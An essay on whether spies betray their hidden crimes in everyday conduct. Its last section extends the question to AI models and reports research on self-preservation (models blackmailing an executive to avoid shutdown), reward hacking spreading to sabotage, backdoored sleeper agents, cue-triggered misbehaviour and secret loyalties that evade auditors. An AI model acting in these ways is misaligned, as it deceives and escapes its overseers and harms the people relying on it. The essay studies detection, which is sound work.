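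After Ames's arrest, some of his colleagues from Rome told the FBI that he had asked about matters unrelated to his job. One said Ames had explained his many questions as a way of keeping up with intelligence. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, none of them had put this on record at the time. They may have remembered correctly, but we don't know how many honest officers asked similar questions, because nobody investigated those officers in a comparable way. One of Ames's subordinates recalled searching the office database and concluding that he was not reporting all his meetings with a Soviet official. Hindsight is less likely to have distorted this more specific memory, since it concerns something she did and a gap in the records that others could check.

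Reports made before an arrest can be biased too. HSToday, a trade publication on homeland security, warns that people give too much weight to first impressions of a colleague and tend to believe information that confirms them.

A fair test would use only signs recorded before anyone suspected the person. It would compare offenders with innocent colleagues of similar age, job and access, and the researchers scoring the files should not know which ones belonged to offenders (blind coding). An agency could run this test without waiting decades for new spies. It could take the old vetting files of, say, 60 convicted spies, remove everything written after suspicion arose, and mix them with 600 files from comparable colleagues.

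Three Pentagon studies of a polygraph test for espionage and sabotage lacked such precautions. Some of the volunteers had committed staged offences and had instructions to confess immediately if they failed the test. When an innocent volunteer failed, the examiner questioned him further and could find another explanation for his reaction, and the researchers then dropped some of these people from the results. They did not search in the same way for reasons to drop the guilty. One of the studies produced an accuracy index of 0.90, but the National Research Council concluded that excluding people in this way had made the test look more accurate than it was.

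The only study of real screening that the committee found covered 769 polygraph tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport. The index was 0.81, but the study fell below the committee's minimum standards. The questions were also about convictions, bankruptcies and recent marijuana use, so the result is weak evidence of how well polygraphs detect spies.

Models of insiders have even less evidence behind them. Greitzer, Noonan and colleagues (2010), at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, used case studies and earlier research to build one that rates employees' behaviour. In many of the crimes, managers and co-workers had noticed stress or disgruntlement but raised no alarm. Such cases again leave out the innocent. The pilot study of the critical-path model did include innocent employees, but it took the offenders' scores from archived cases, so it does not meet the standard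 either. Noonan (2018), in *Spy the Lie*, wrote that insider research has sparse data and no ground truth, meaning that researchers cannot be certain who in a sample is guilty.

Machine-learning software that monitors employees' computers has the same problem. It compares each person's logins, downloads and emails with a normal pattern and flags departures from it. Because malicious insiders are so rare, researchers often test such software on simulated ones, and a false-alarm rate from a simulation may not hold in a working office. Even if the software wrongly flagged only one employee in 1,000 each day, an agency with 10,000 employees would get ten false alarms a day, or about 2,500 in a working year.

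### Offering help instead of accusing

People who run warning-sign programmes can accept this arithmetic and still defend the programmes, because they intend a sign to prompt help or a closer look, not an accusation. If the sign in the first example is heavy drinking, the 999 innocent people who show it still drink too much. An agency that offers them treatment has not wronged them, and it may prevent one or two from ever selling secrets, even if nobody can tell which ones.

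This seems right for help that employees want and can accept without risking their clearances. A closer look takes more work. If each inquiry took an investigator two weeks, checking 1,007 people would take about 40 working years. An inquiry can also harm an innocent person, as it did Ames's colleague with the inheritance.

Doctors who use an imperfect screening test can often follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The National Research Council noted that the polygraph has no such follow-up test, and advised that agencies, if they use the polygraph at all, treat a failed result only as a reason for a detailed investigation. Other warning signs are also more useful when investigators can check them. An investigator can check a colleague's report of unexplained wealth against bank records, but has no equivalent record for a report that someone seems bitter.

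Programmes can also deter people they would never catch. The National Research Council accepted that polygraph tests may discourage offences and produce admissions, but attributed this to what people believe about the machine. It knew of no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a working polygraph than with a fake one they believe is real. Deterrence may therefore be a reason to keep a test, but it is not evidence that the results are accurate.

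### What result would settle the dispute

The most useful number would be how many times more often a sign appears in the earlier files of offenders than in those of comparable colleagues. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a flagged person is guilty.

| How many times as common among spies | Workforce with one spy in 1,000 | Short list with one spy in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equally common) | 0.1% | 2.5% |
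| 4 | 0.4% | 9% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 17% |
| 100 | 9% | 72% |

If blind coding produced ratios close to 1, the sceptics would be right that the signs identify nobody, even on a short list. Ratios between 4 and 8 would justify using the signs to decide whom to investigate first on such a list, but not to screen a workforce. Screening would require a ratio of around 100 or more.

Heavy drinking can't plausibly be 100 times as common among spies as among their colleagues. Herbig and Wiskoff recorded it in 27 percent of the spies they studied, so fewer than three in 1,000 colleagues would have to drink heavily. Even if the records missed many cases and every spy drank heavily, the share among colleagues would have to be 1 percent. CIA managers described alcohol abuse among operations officers as common.

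Researchers should also test whether the signs add anything once investigators have checked access and finances. For example, if two suspects have the same access and equally unexplained deposits, knowing that one of them drinks may or may not help to identify the spy. A sign might have a respectable ratio by itself and still add nothing to what the bank statements show. The result would favour the practitioners if the signs improved on the records, and the auditors if they did not.

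Testing whether a programme prevents harm requires a different method, because if the programme works there is no spy to identify. An agency could offer confidential help at randomly chosen sites first, then compare later security breaches there with those at sites still waiting for it. The researchers would have to count lesser offences, such as taking classified papers home. They would also have to find these by inspection instead of relying on reports, because staff at sites with better support might report more of them.

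## Whether a hidden crime changes the rest of a person's conduct

Colleagues can recognise a spy by his conduct only if spies also tend to be unusual in other parts of their lives. Nobody has yet made a fair comparison of spies' old files with those of innocent colleagues, but we can still ask whether there is reason to expect a difference.

One hypothesis is that a person's dispositions are linked. A man who can betray his colleagues for ten years presumably has a weak conscience, so he should also cheat on his expenses or deceive his wife. If his conscience is sound, the deception should wear him down, and he may start to drink or fall behind at work. The rival hypothesis is that people compartmentalize, keeping one part of their conduct and its justification apart from the rest. If a spy regards his spying as a separate matter, he should otherwise behave much like anyone else.

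Every spy has to lie to the officials who vet him, so those lies fit both hypotheses and don't show whether he is dishonest in general. The hypotheses make different predictions about dishonesty that the crime did not require and about strain that began after the crime did. Ames is a poor test because his faults began before his spying. Spies with good reputations are a better test. If a person's dispositions are linked, investigators who look closely should find some trouble even in these spies' lives.

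### Ana Montes

Ana Montes worked as an analyst at the American military's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) from 1985 until the FBI arrested her on 21 September 2001. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) is based on interviews with Montes and 78 current and former officials, and on more than 250,000 pages of documents.

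Cuban intelligence recruited Ana Montes in late 1984, when she was a paralegal at the Justice Department. Her DIA colleagues met her only after that, so they could not have noticed a change. But investigators had vetted her in 1980, and people who knew her then called her loyal, very moral and extremely independent. When investigators vetted her again in 1991, after six years of spying, five supervisors and co-workers all spoke well of her.

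Montes's managers at DIA gave her difficult jobs and praised the results. She became one of the Pentagon's leading experts on Cuba and won awards she later said were somewhat embarrassing. Some colleagues found her cold. She seldom left her desk, and at office birthday parties she fidgeted and went back to work as soon as she could. Behind her back, people called her "la otra", Spanish for "the other" or "the outsider". She said she had sacrificed a normal life, so the spying may have made her more solitary, but people had already called her extremely independent in 1980, before she met the Cubans.

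Her spying did change her behaviour in one respect. As a graduate student she had openly criticised American policy in Central America. When an investigator questioned her about her loyalty in 1986, she realised she would have to be more careful. She stopped voicing her opinions at work, tried not to write anything she could not support with intelligence reports, and searched the computer system only for subjects she could justify. Her supervisors would have seen these precautions as good professional habits.

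On her application to DIA, Montes also gave a false date for an incident that seems to have involved illegal drugs (the published review blacks out the details). She put it in 1979, but it happened in 1982, while she was working for the government. She also seems to have claimed a master's degree about three years before her university awarded it. In 1991 she corrected the date of the incident herself. An official wrote that she would "twist the truth" to suit her needs, but the lie was six years old and she kept her access to secrets. This is only weak evidence for the first hypothesis, because plenty of innocent applicants have probably been less than truthful about drugs to get a government job.

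The evidence of strain is mixed. Press accounts after her conviction described panic attacks, crying spells and treatment with antidepressants in the late 1990s. But she told the officials who debriefed her that she had "felt morally rewarded". From about 1986 to 1998 she met her Cuban handlers every two or three weeks without any decline in her work, and her appraisals showed no sign of strain.

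Montes came under suspicion twice. In 1996 a DIA employee expressed concern about her, but a security review found too little to pursue. Scott Carmichael, the DIA investigator who interviewed her at the time, later wrote that he matched her to an unidentified Cuban agent the FBI was looking for, using clues about the agent's travel and computer access. The colleague's concern had put her name on file, but investigators needed records to connect her with the spy. An official told the inspectors that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky."

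### Kendall Myers and Manuel Rocha

Kendall Myers taught at the State Department's training institute and later analysed intelligence on Europe. Cuban intelligence recruited him and his wife, Gwendolyn, in 1979, and they worked for it for nearly 30 years, according to the Department of Justice's *Former State Department Official Sentenced to Life in Prison*. He was a descendant of Alexander Graham Bell, and prosecutors called him a child of wealth and privilege, according to CBS News. The Myerses were also a well-known boating couple, according to *Sailing couple admits to spying for Cuba* in the trade magazine Trade Only Today.

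Myers lied to background investigators from 1983 to 2007, but he had to do so to keep his clearance. The published accounts don't mention drinking, debts or any dishonesty unconnected with Cuba. In court he said that he had meant the United States no harm and had wanted to help Cubans who felt threatened by it, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Analyst sentenced for spying for Cuba*. Unlike most spies, he could discuss his spying at home, which may have made the secret easier to bear.

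Myers's computer use was more revealing. Although he specialized in Europe, he opened more than 200 intelligence reports about Cuba in his last 14 months at the State Department, about three a week. The Department of Justice does not explain what first drew attention to him. In April 2009 the FBI sent an undercover source to meet the couple, who described their code names and recalled handing over information by exchanging shopping carts in a grocery store.

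Manuel Rocha rose much higher, serving on the National Security Council, which advises the president, and as ambassador to Bolivia, according to the Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Ambassador and National Security Council Official Charged with Secretly Acting*. He had secretly worked for Cuba since 1981, Salomon and Mustian reported in April 2024 in *Former US ambassador sentenced to 15 years in prison*.

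Rocha's colleagues took him for a conservative. He called this reputation a "legend", a spy's word for an invented identity, in conversations that an undercover FBI agent recorded. Like Montes, he changed his public conduct to protect his spying, and the change made him look less like a Cuban agent to anyone watching for signs of sympathy with Havana.

The University of Navarra's *Embajador de EEUU y espía para Cuba* (2024) states that Rocha never drew suspicion during his career. The Associated Press later reported that a Cuban defector had warned a former CIA officer about him in 2006. The officer thought the warning was an attempt to smear a well-known anti-communist but passed it on, and the CIA was also sceptical. The government has not said publicly what led the FBI to approach Rocha.

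It is also unclear how Rocha bore the secret. He pleaded guilty, so there was no trial at which colleagues and relatives might have testified, and CBS News (2024) noted that little had emerged even about what he did for Cuba. A Justice Department official said that he had "lived a lie", but this describes the deception and is not evidence of whether the secret strained him.

### What else Hanssen was hiding

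Montes, Myers and Rocha spied mainly out of conviction, and investigators reported little other wrongdoing by any of them. Robert Hanssen had much more to hide. In late 1989 he began a year-long relationship with Priscilla Sue Galey, a stripper. According to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, he bought her a Mercedes, gave her a credit card and paid for her to accompany him on an official trip to Hong Kong. In 1991 he suggested that the KGB try to recruit his closest friend, Jack Hoschouer, a military attaché at the American embassy in Bonn.

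Hanssen betrayed his wife, Bonnie, in other ways too. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Wilder, 2017) reports that he secretly filmed the two of them in their bedroom for a male friend and posted pornographic stories about her online. Hoschouer told Time that in the 1990s Hanssen asked him to look for a drug used in rapes to give Bonnie. Hoschouer said he stalled until Hanssen dropped the idea.

Hanssen's character does seem to have been consistent. He deceived his wife, his friend and his employer, and treated their trust as his to use. But he hid the other deceptions from the FBI about as well as he hid the spying. Colleagues knew him as a man who went to mass every day, and even those who disliked him had no reason to suspect an affair.

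The first hypothesis can therefore be true of a spy without helping his colleagues detect him, because someone practised at concealing one betrayal can probably conceal others. His wider dishonesty would help an investigator only where it left a record or a witness, such as Galey's travel to Hong Kong or Hoschouer's memory of his conversations with Hanssen. Myers and Rocha may also have had such secrets. Nobody has reported any, but Hanssen's became public only because his arrest led people to look.

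### Charney's ten stages

In *NOIR*, the psychiatrist David Charney proposes an account that combines the two hypotheses. He bases it on interviews with Hanssen, whom he saw in jail for about two hours a week for a year. He did the same with Earl Pitts, another FBI agent who spied for Moscow, and with Brian Regan, who had worked for the Air Force and the agency that runs American spy satellites.

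Charney argues that spies are made by what happens to them, and that no fixed type of personality predicts who will become one. NOIR4USA's *The Ten Life Stages of the Insider Spy*, published by his organisation, sets out the course of a spy's life:

1. Early experiences leave him sensitive to failure.
2. Stresses pile up.
3. He reaches a crisis, which he resolves by deciding to spy.
4. A foreign service has recruited him, and he feels a euphoria that soon wears off.
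5. Remorse follows, as on the morning after.
6. He settles into an active career as a spy.
7. He goes dormant, perhaps more than once.
8. He approaches arrest.
9. The authorities arrest him.
10. He broods in jail.

An intolerable sense of personal failure, which other people might try to relieve with alcohol, drives him to the third stage, according to NOIR4USA. The spying itself is an "out-of-character leap", Charney told Psychology Today, so it need not resemble anything else the person has done. But the strain builds up afterwards and, according to the magazine, compartmentalization eventually becomes unsustainable.

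The ten stages are based on only three men, all of them in jail, where it is comfortable to tell a story of bad luck and remorse. The organisation's website quotes Jeffrey Carney, who spied for East Germany, as saying that the account made him tremble with recognition. His testimonial is not an independent test of the stages, and the authorities had caught him too.

Some of the other evidence fits Charney's account badly. Hanssen did go dormant, but fear of exposure explains his pauses just as well as remorse does. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney and Irvin, 2016) summarises Project Slammer's prison interviews, which suggested that excitement fades and stress grows, but also that spies show no remorse until after their arrest. So if the remorse of the fifth stage exists, colleagues would not see it. Compartmentalization may be unsustainable, but it can still last a long time. Montes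 kept it up for more than 16 years and Myers for nearly 30.

### Wilder's three elements

Wilder is closer to the view that a person's dispositions are linked. She thinks spying requires a personality dysfunction, a crisis and an easy opportunity. The dysfunctions she describes are psychopathy (remorseless manipulation of others), narcissism and immaturity, and she expects each to cause trouble at work. Narcissists, for example, break rules they think are beneath them and attack anyone who criticises them.

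Wilder draws on case studies and on Project Slammer, which by then had interviewed more than 40 spies. She also cites a survey, taken after Ames's arrest, in which 1,790 randomly chosen CIA employees ranked emotional instability as the greatest vulnerability. But the survey measured only what employees believed, soon after a notorious case had shaped their views. Wilder says that there are too few arrested spies to support statistical predictions. Even in 1984 and 1985, which were exceptional years, the FBI arrested a total of 20 people for espionage. More than 1.2 million people held top secret clearances in 2015.

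Her article covers spies who act mainly out of self-interest and excludes those who think they are serving a moral cause, so Montes and Myers would largely fall outside it. This difference in motive may explain much of the disagreement about whether spies are visibly disturbed. Somebody who spies because he feels cheated of promotion is likely to have shown his resentment, but a spy who believes she is protecting Cuba from invasion need not treat her colleagues or handle her debts any differently.

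Wilder also gives examples in which visible strain would have been a poor guide to spying. The crisis that leads someone to spy can be invisible. Jim Nicholson, a CIA officer who volunteered to the Russians in 1994, seemed to be doing well in his career and lived a comfortable middle-class life, but he felt humiliated because he had no savings and could not give his children more. Spying can even steady a person for a while. Carney had been contemplating suicide on the night he crossed into East Berlin, and Wilder thinks that working for the East Germans temporarily gave him stability and a sense of purpose, so his colleagues might have seen him improve.

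### Why the spies we know about are a poor sample

Charney and Wilder both studied people the authorities had caught. Wilder acknowledges that more capable spies may have escaped, but replies that many of those in prison had also been certain they would never be caught. Nicholson thought his methods were better than Ames's and lasted about two years. But the overconfidence of the spies who were caught doesn't show that the successful ones resemble them.

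The size of the resulting error depends on how much a troubled life raises the chance of arrest. Suppose there are 200 long-term spies, 100 visibly troubled at work and 100 composed. The authorities catch 60 of the troubled spies and 20 of the composed ones. Years later, the foreign service's archive opens and names all 200.

| | Troubled | Composed | Share troubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught before the archive opened | 60 | 20 | 75% |
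| Named only by the archive | 40 | 80 | 33% |
| All spies in the archive | 100 | 100 | 50% |

A psychologist who interviewed only the prisoners would conclude that three-quarters of spies are visibly troubled. If she studied only the newly exposed spies, she would underestimate that share, because they had avoided being caught until then. To get the right answer, she would need to study everyone on the list, including those already in prison.

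### Melita Norwood and the opened archives

Such archives exist. In the Venona project, American codebreakers deciphered parts of Soviet intelligence telegrams, mostly from the 1940s, and the government began to release them in 1995. Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist, secretly copied notes from its files and brought them to Britain in 1992. After East Germany collapsed, the files of its security ministry, the Stasi, became available to researchers and to the people it had spied on. In each case, agents were identified because a foreign service had written about them, regardless of how they behaved in the rest of their lives.

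Melita Norwood is the best-known example from Mitrokhin's notes. She was a secretary at a British metals research association that contributed to the atomic bomb project, and she passed its secrets to Moscow for more than three decades, beginning in the 1930s. The public learned of it in September 1999, when she was 87 and living quietly in a London suburb. She said she had acted from conviction and had not wanted money. Britain did not prosecute her.

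Her neighbours were astonished, though they knew that she was a communist. Unlike Rocha, she had made no secret of her politics. But her communism was long-standing, and she shared it with many thousands of other people in Britain, few of whom were spies. A parliamentary inquiry reported in 2000 that MI5, the British security service, had concluded in 1965 that she had been a spy in the 1940s, but it had no evidence it could use in court.

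Theodore Hall, identified through Venona, was a 19-year-old Harvard physicist when he gave the Soviets secrets of the bomb from Los Alamos. The FBI questioned him in 1951, and he admitted nothing. He was never tried, went on to a career in biological research, and died in Cambridge, England, in November 1999, aged 74. Both he and Norwood appear to have lived settled lives, as we would expect from the argument about selection. But they are also the two people journalists most wanted to write about, because a grandmother and a Cambridge scientist made such unlikely spies.

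A study comparing the ordinary conduct of every agent in such an archive with that of their colleagues would avoid that problem, but nobody seems to have published one. Herbig's database of American spies begins in 1947, so it leaves out most of the wartime agents whom Venona revealed.

The archives also have gaps. The codebreakers read only some of the telegrams, and many agents appear in them under cover names that nobody has matched to a person. Mitrokhin copied what he had time for and thought important. The Stasi's foreign branch destroyed most of its files before researchers could read them. The officers who wrote the surviving records were interested in what an agent delivered and had little reason to note his everyday conduct, such as whether he was late for work. A researcher would therefore need to take the names from the archive and the evidence of conduct from elsewhere, ideally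 personnel files that employers completed before they knew the employee was a spy.

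## Whether a hidden aim shows in an AI model's general behaviour

Nobody has compared spies with their innocent colleagues, but the equivalent comparison is easy to make with AI models. Researchers can take two copies of the same model, train one to do something harmful, and ask both the same unrelated questions. The answers are evidence about whether a model with a hidden objective, meaning an aim it pursues without telling its users or testers, would show signs of it in the rest of its behaviour.

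### Why security specialists compare models with insiders

In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* (2025), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They argue that the definition also fits AI if "person" is replaced with "entity". But they admit that security staff struggle to find valid signs of emerging risk even in people, and they think it is harder still to know what to look for in a model. Anyone who applies a list of warning signs from personnel security to AI is therefore using a method that has not been shown to work on people.

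Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, goes further in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo that calls the risk from misaligned models "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. It uses the American government's definition of insider risk, which requires authorised access and harm but no malice. Hanssen and Montes had such access, and models now have it too, since they run on classified military networks. In laboratory tests, models have also sabotaged tasks and given false accounts of what they did, though the memo cautions that models which misbehave in adversarial tests won't necessarily do so in use. The comparison is reasonable for the damage, because a leaked file is equally harmful whoever leaks it, but it is less helpful for detection, which depends on the traces the leaker leaves.

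In *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, Melissa Graves (2026), who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, concludes from the Hanssen and Ames cases that insiders who understand the checks on them can shape what those checks reveal. Her closest parallel to an AI model is Kim Philby, who spied for Moscow while running the anti-Soviet section of British intelligence, and so could influence how his own service interpreted the evidence. A model that selects and summarises reports for analysts would have similar influence, and could distort their conclusions even without a motive.

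### Where the comparison fails

Investigators found Ames through his bank deposits and Walker through his former wife. An AI model has no salary, debts or family, so neither kind of evidence exists for it. The stressors in the critical-path model, such as divorce and missed promotions, have no obvious counterpart in an AI model either.

Companies also run many copies of the same model at once. Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* compares disloyal employees with "schemers", models that secretly work against their developer. It is very unlikely that even a tenth of a company's staff are spies, so a colleague chosen at random to review a suspicious act is probably loyal. But if a model schemes in one setting, its copies may well scheme in others. An agency with ten spies among 10,000 employees has to find them, whereas a company running 10,000 copies of one model may have no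 schemers or 10,000, so it has to decide whether to trust the model at all.

A developer that catches one copy of a model misbehaving can run experiments on the other copies, which are identical, whereas the FBI may catch one spy and still miss the others. Researchers can also erase a model's memory of a conversation and try again with a different question. But Redwood Research expects models to take far more actions than human spies do, which would make a few harmful ones easier to hide.

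Training also produces a model's character, and can change it quickly. In 2025 Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a fictional firm's email. The messages showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in such simulations, and most showed some tendency to blackmail. It has since suggested that the models had absorbed decades of fiction about machines that resist being switched off. According to Graves, Anthropic reported in May 2026 that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a blackmail rate near zero. So one version's record is a poor guide to the next version's character. Politeness is also weak evidence of good character, because developers train models to be polite and helpful in conversation.

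The last difference favours the people auditing AI. Researchers can study a model's training data and partly interpret the calculations that produce its answers, whereas nobody could directly examine Hanssen's thoughts.

### Training a model to write insecure code

The best-known test of whether a narrow fault spreads is described in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by Jan Betley and colleagues, which Nature later published in a revised form. They fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with a programming task, and the reply gave code with a security hole without warning the user about it.

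The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. In some of its answers, the model praised Nazis, gave false answers to factual questions or offered dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, put the rate of bad answers at 20 percent. Betley and colleagues used the term "emergent misalignment" for broad bad behaviour that appears in a model after training on a narrow bad task.

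They also trained two control models. One learned from secure code written for the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its examples had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. Neither model gave broadly bad answers to the usual questions. Since the second control also learned from the insecure code, the code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that adding a security hole unasked implies a malicious author, while providing one for a class does not.

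*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance or mathematics also caused broad misalignment, and more of it than insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. The researchers also found patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to a "misaligned persona" and control the effect. If they are right, fine-tuning on one kind of bad act shifts the model's general character, much as the first hypothesis about spies would predict.

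The effect is also much easier to see than any sign Montes's colleagues had. If each answer had a 20 percent chance of being bad, ten unrelated questions would produce at least one bad answer about 89 percent of the time. But a model that praises Nazis to a stranger is not concealing anything. The experiment shows that a narrow fault can spread, but not that it would spread in a model that was trying to conceal it.

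### How far the fault spreads

The largest comparison so far found enormous differences between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 sets of bad examples and tested them with 3,202 questions and tasks covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. They left out questions on the subject of the training. They then measured how much of the remaining room for bad behaviour each model had used up:

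shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means the share of a model's answers that were deceptive was the same before and after training. If the share rose from 60 percent to 80 percent, the shift is 0.5, because it rose by half of the 40 points it could have risen.

| Model | Average shift, all behaviours | Deception | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 |
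| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.088 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

Models trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly shifted, so the bad content of the examples caused the shift. Model size did not predict how far the fault spread. The two extremes in the table need some caution. Ministral-3-14B also became worse at ordinary tasks, so some of its bad answers may be plain mistakes. The training method may have reached only part of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual network, so its result may reflect the method more than the model's character.

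A narrow test can mislead. A tester who asked Gemma-4-31B for dangerous content would have found almost no change, although its deception score had risen sharply. The eight questions that Betley and colleagues introduced, and that most later researchers have used, also missed changes. Averaged over all eight models, training on insecure code produced a score of 0.00 on those questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. One set of mathematics examples also scored 0.00, with a shift of 0.31 in deception. These shifts are less dramatic than they sound, because the models' answers were often deceptive before the training. From a starting rate of 60 percent, a shift of 0.31 is a rise to about 72 percent. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once on each set and relied on other AI models to grade the answers.

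Smaller experiments suggest that the spread depends heavily on details of the training. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers trained six models on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports, and mixed in ordinary conversations. Only one became broadly misaligned, giving bad answers 18 percent of the time. The researchers credited the ordinary conversations with suppressing the effect in the other five.

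*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a sceptical study, found that the length of training answers can affect whether a model appears misaligned. The researchers trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. The model became misaligned in the first phase, but about 40 examples of sound advice seemed to reverse this, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. The sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid reversal largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. They tested only one model, and they did reproduce the original effect. Still, a sign that changes with the length of the training examples is not a dependable indicator of a model's character.

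### A model that learned to cheat on coding tests

In all these experiments, researchers supplied the bad answers. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment*, a study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues that came closer to how models are ordinarily developed. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model can score well by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, for example by making a test pass when the code doesn't work.

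The Anthropic team taught a model about such tricks and then trained it on some of the company's real coding tasks, where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat. It also began to do things nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage research code.

The team then applied ordinary safety training, which uses people's preferences between answers to steer the model towards helpful and harmless replies. The training prompts resembled chat. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained in agentic tests, where the model carries out a task in several steps with tools such as a code editor. For example, a model that had misbehaved in 30 percent of runs might still do so in 21 percent.

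This result doesn't neatly fit either hypothesis about human character. Cheating first led to other bad behaviour, as if the model's dispositions were linked. Safety training then confined that behaviour to one kind of work, so anyone who judged the model by talking to it would have missed the problem.

The team had more success when it told the model during training that cheating was allowed, which reduced the spread by 75 to 90 percent. This supports Betley and colleagues' suggestion that the spread depends on what the bad act implies about the one who commits it. Anthropic has started using the technique, called inoculation prompting, to train its own models.

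### Bad behaviour that appears only with a cue

Researchers have known since at least 2017 that a neural network can behave normally until something in its input triggers different behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted harmful behaviour that appeared only in response to a chosen trigger. They then tried three kinds of safety training, including one that punished bad behaviour they had provoked, and under some conditions the planted behaviour survived all three. Barez, Wu and colleagues cite the experiment in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internal workings, in arguing that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust against deceptive models. Anthropic researchers published a follow-up later in 2024, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, in which they used simple classifiers to predict from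 a model's internal activity when it was about to misbehave. The classifiers scored above 0.99 on the accuracy index on which the polygraph scored 0.86 in laboratory studies. But these researchers had planted the behaviour themselves and could check the classifiers against it, which an auditor with an unfamiliar model could not do.

A cue can also become a trigger without anyone planning it. Betley and colleagues trained one model to continue lists of numbers, using examples from another model that had been told to be evil. The trained model gave bad answers only when the questions resembled those examples. A second model, trained to write insecure code, gave bad answers 65 percent of the time when the format of the questions evoked programming, up from 20 percent. When a third was trained to write insecure code only if a marker appeared in the prompt, it was broadly misaligned only when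 the marker was there.

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether common remedies remove emergent misalignment or leave it to appear only when such cues are present. The remedies were mixing harmless examples in with the bad ones, training on harmless examples afterwards, and presenting the bad behaviour as acceptable.

| Training | Bad answers to ordinary questions | Bad answers with a cue |
|---|---|---|
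| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish (GPT-4o) | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions about the sea or fish |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversation (GPT-4o) | Under 0.4% | 22.3% when asked to format the answer as code |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful replies (GPT-4o) | Near 0% | 0.41% when asked to format the answer as code |
| Insecure code requested for legitimate purposes (GPT-4.1) | Near 0% | 7.1% when the question mentions preparing a class |

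The last row revises the original result, in which the control, insecure code written for a good reason, had seemed free of the fault. A newer model trained on that code gave bad answers when the question resembled the training examples. GPT-4o showed little of this effect, at only 0.3 percent. The third row is more encouraging because the later training removed nearly all the bad behaviour, with or without a cue.

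When the cue was present, the models misbehaved even on subjects unrelated to the ones used to train them to do harm. The model trained on poisonous recipes gave harmful answers to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip. The fault had spread widely, but ordinary questions without the cue did not reveal it.

Some of the cues would be very hard to guess without seeing the training examples. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, along with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without that instruction, most of the models hardly ever claimed to be Hitler. But some did when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", apparently because the wording resembled the original instruction, despite its opposite meaning.

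### Loyalty to an undisclosed principal

The closest counterpart to a spy is a model with a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* uses this term for a model that advances the interests of a particular state, company executive or other actor without disclosing this to its users or auditors. Researchers have produced small-scale examples in openly available models, and auditors who could only question these models and read their answers failed to detect the loyalty.

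The paper contrasts this with emergent misalignment, which has no particular beneficiary. A model that favours one company need not praise Nazis or recommend poison, just as Montes did not need to cheat on her expenses. Its conduct might differ from an honest model's only where that company's interests are at stake. Auditors can use this narrowness by testing whether a model treats one person or organisation differently from comparable ones. The paper adds that one widely used model regularly checked a particular individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

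The paper argues for more research, and its examples are demonstrations. A few demonstrations are enough to disprove the claim that a hidden loyalty must show up in the rest of a model's behaviour, but they don't show how common secret loyalties are.

### What good behaviour in tests rules out

Broad misbehaviour is stronger evidence that a model has a hidden objective than good behaviour is that it has none. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model in ten has a hidden objective, and that 30 percent of those models misbehave broadly in tests, compared with 1 percent of the others. By Bayes' rule, a model that misbehaves broadly has about a 77 percent chance of having a hidden objective. A model that behaves well still has about a 7 percent chance, down only slightly from 10 percent before testing.

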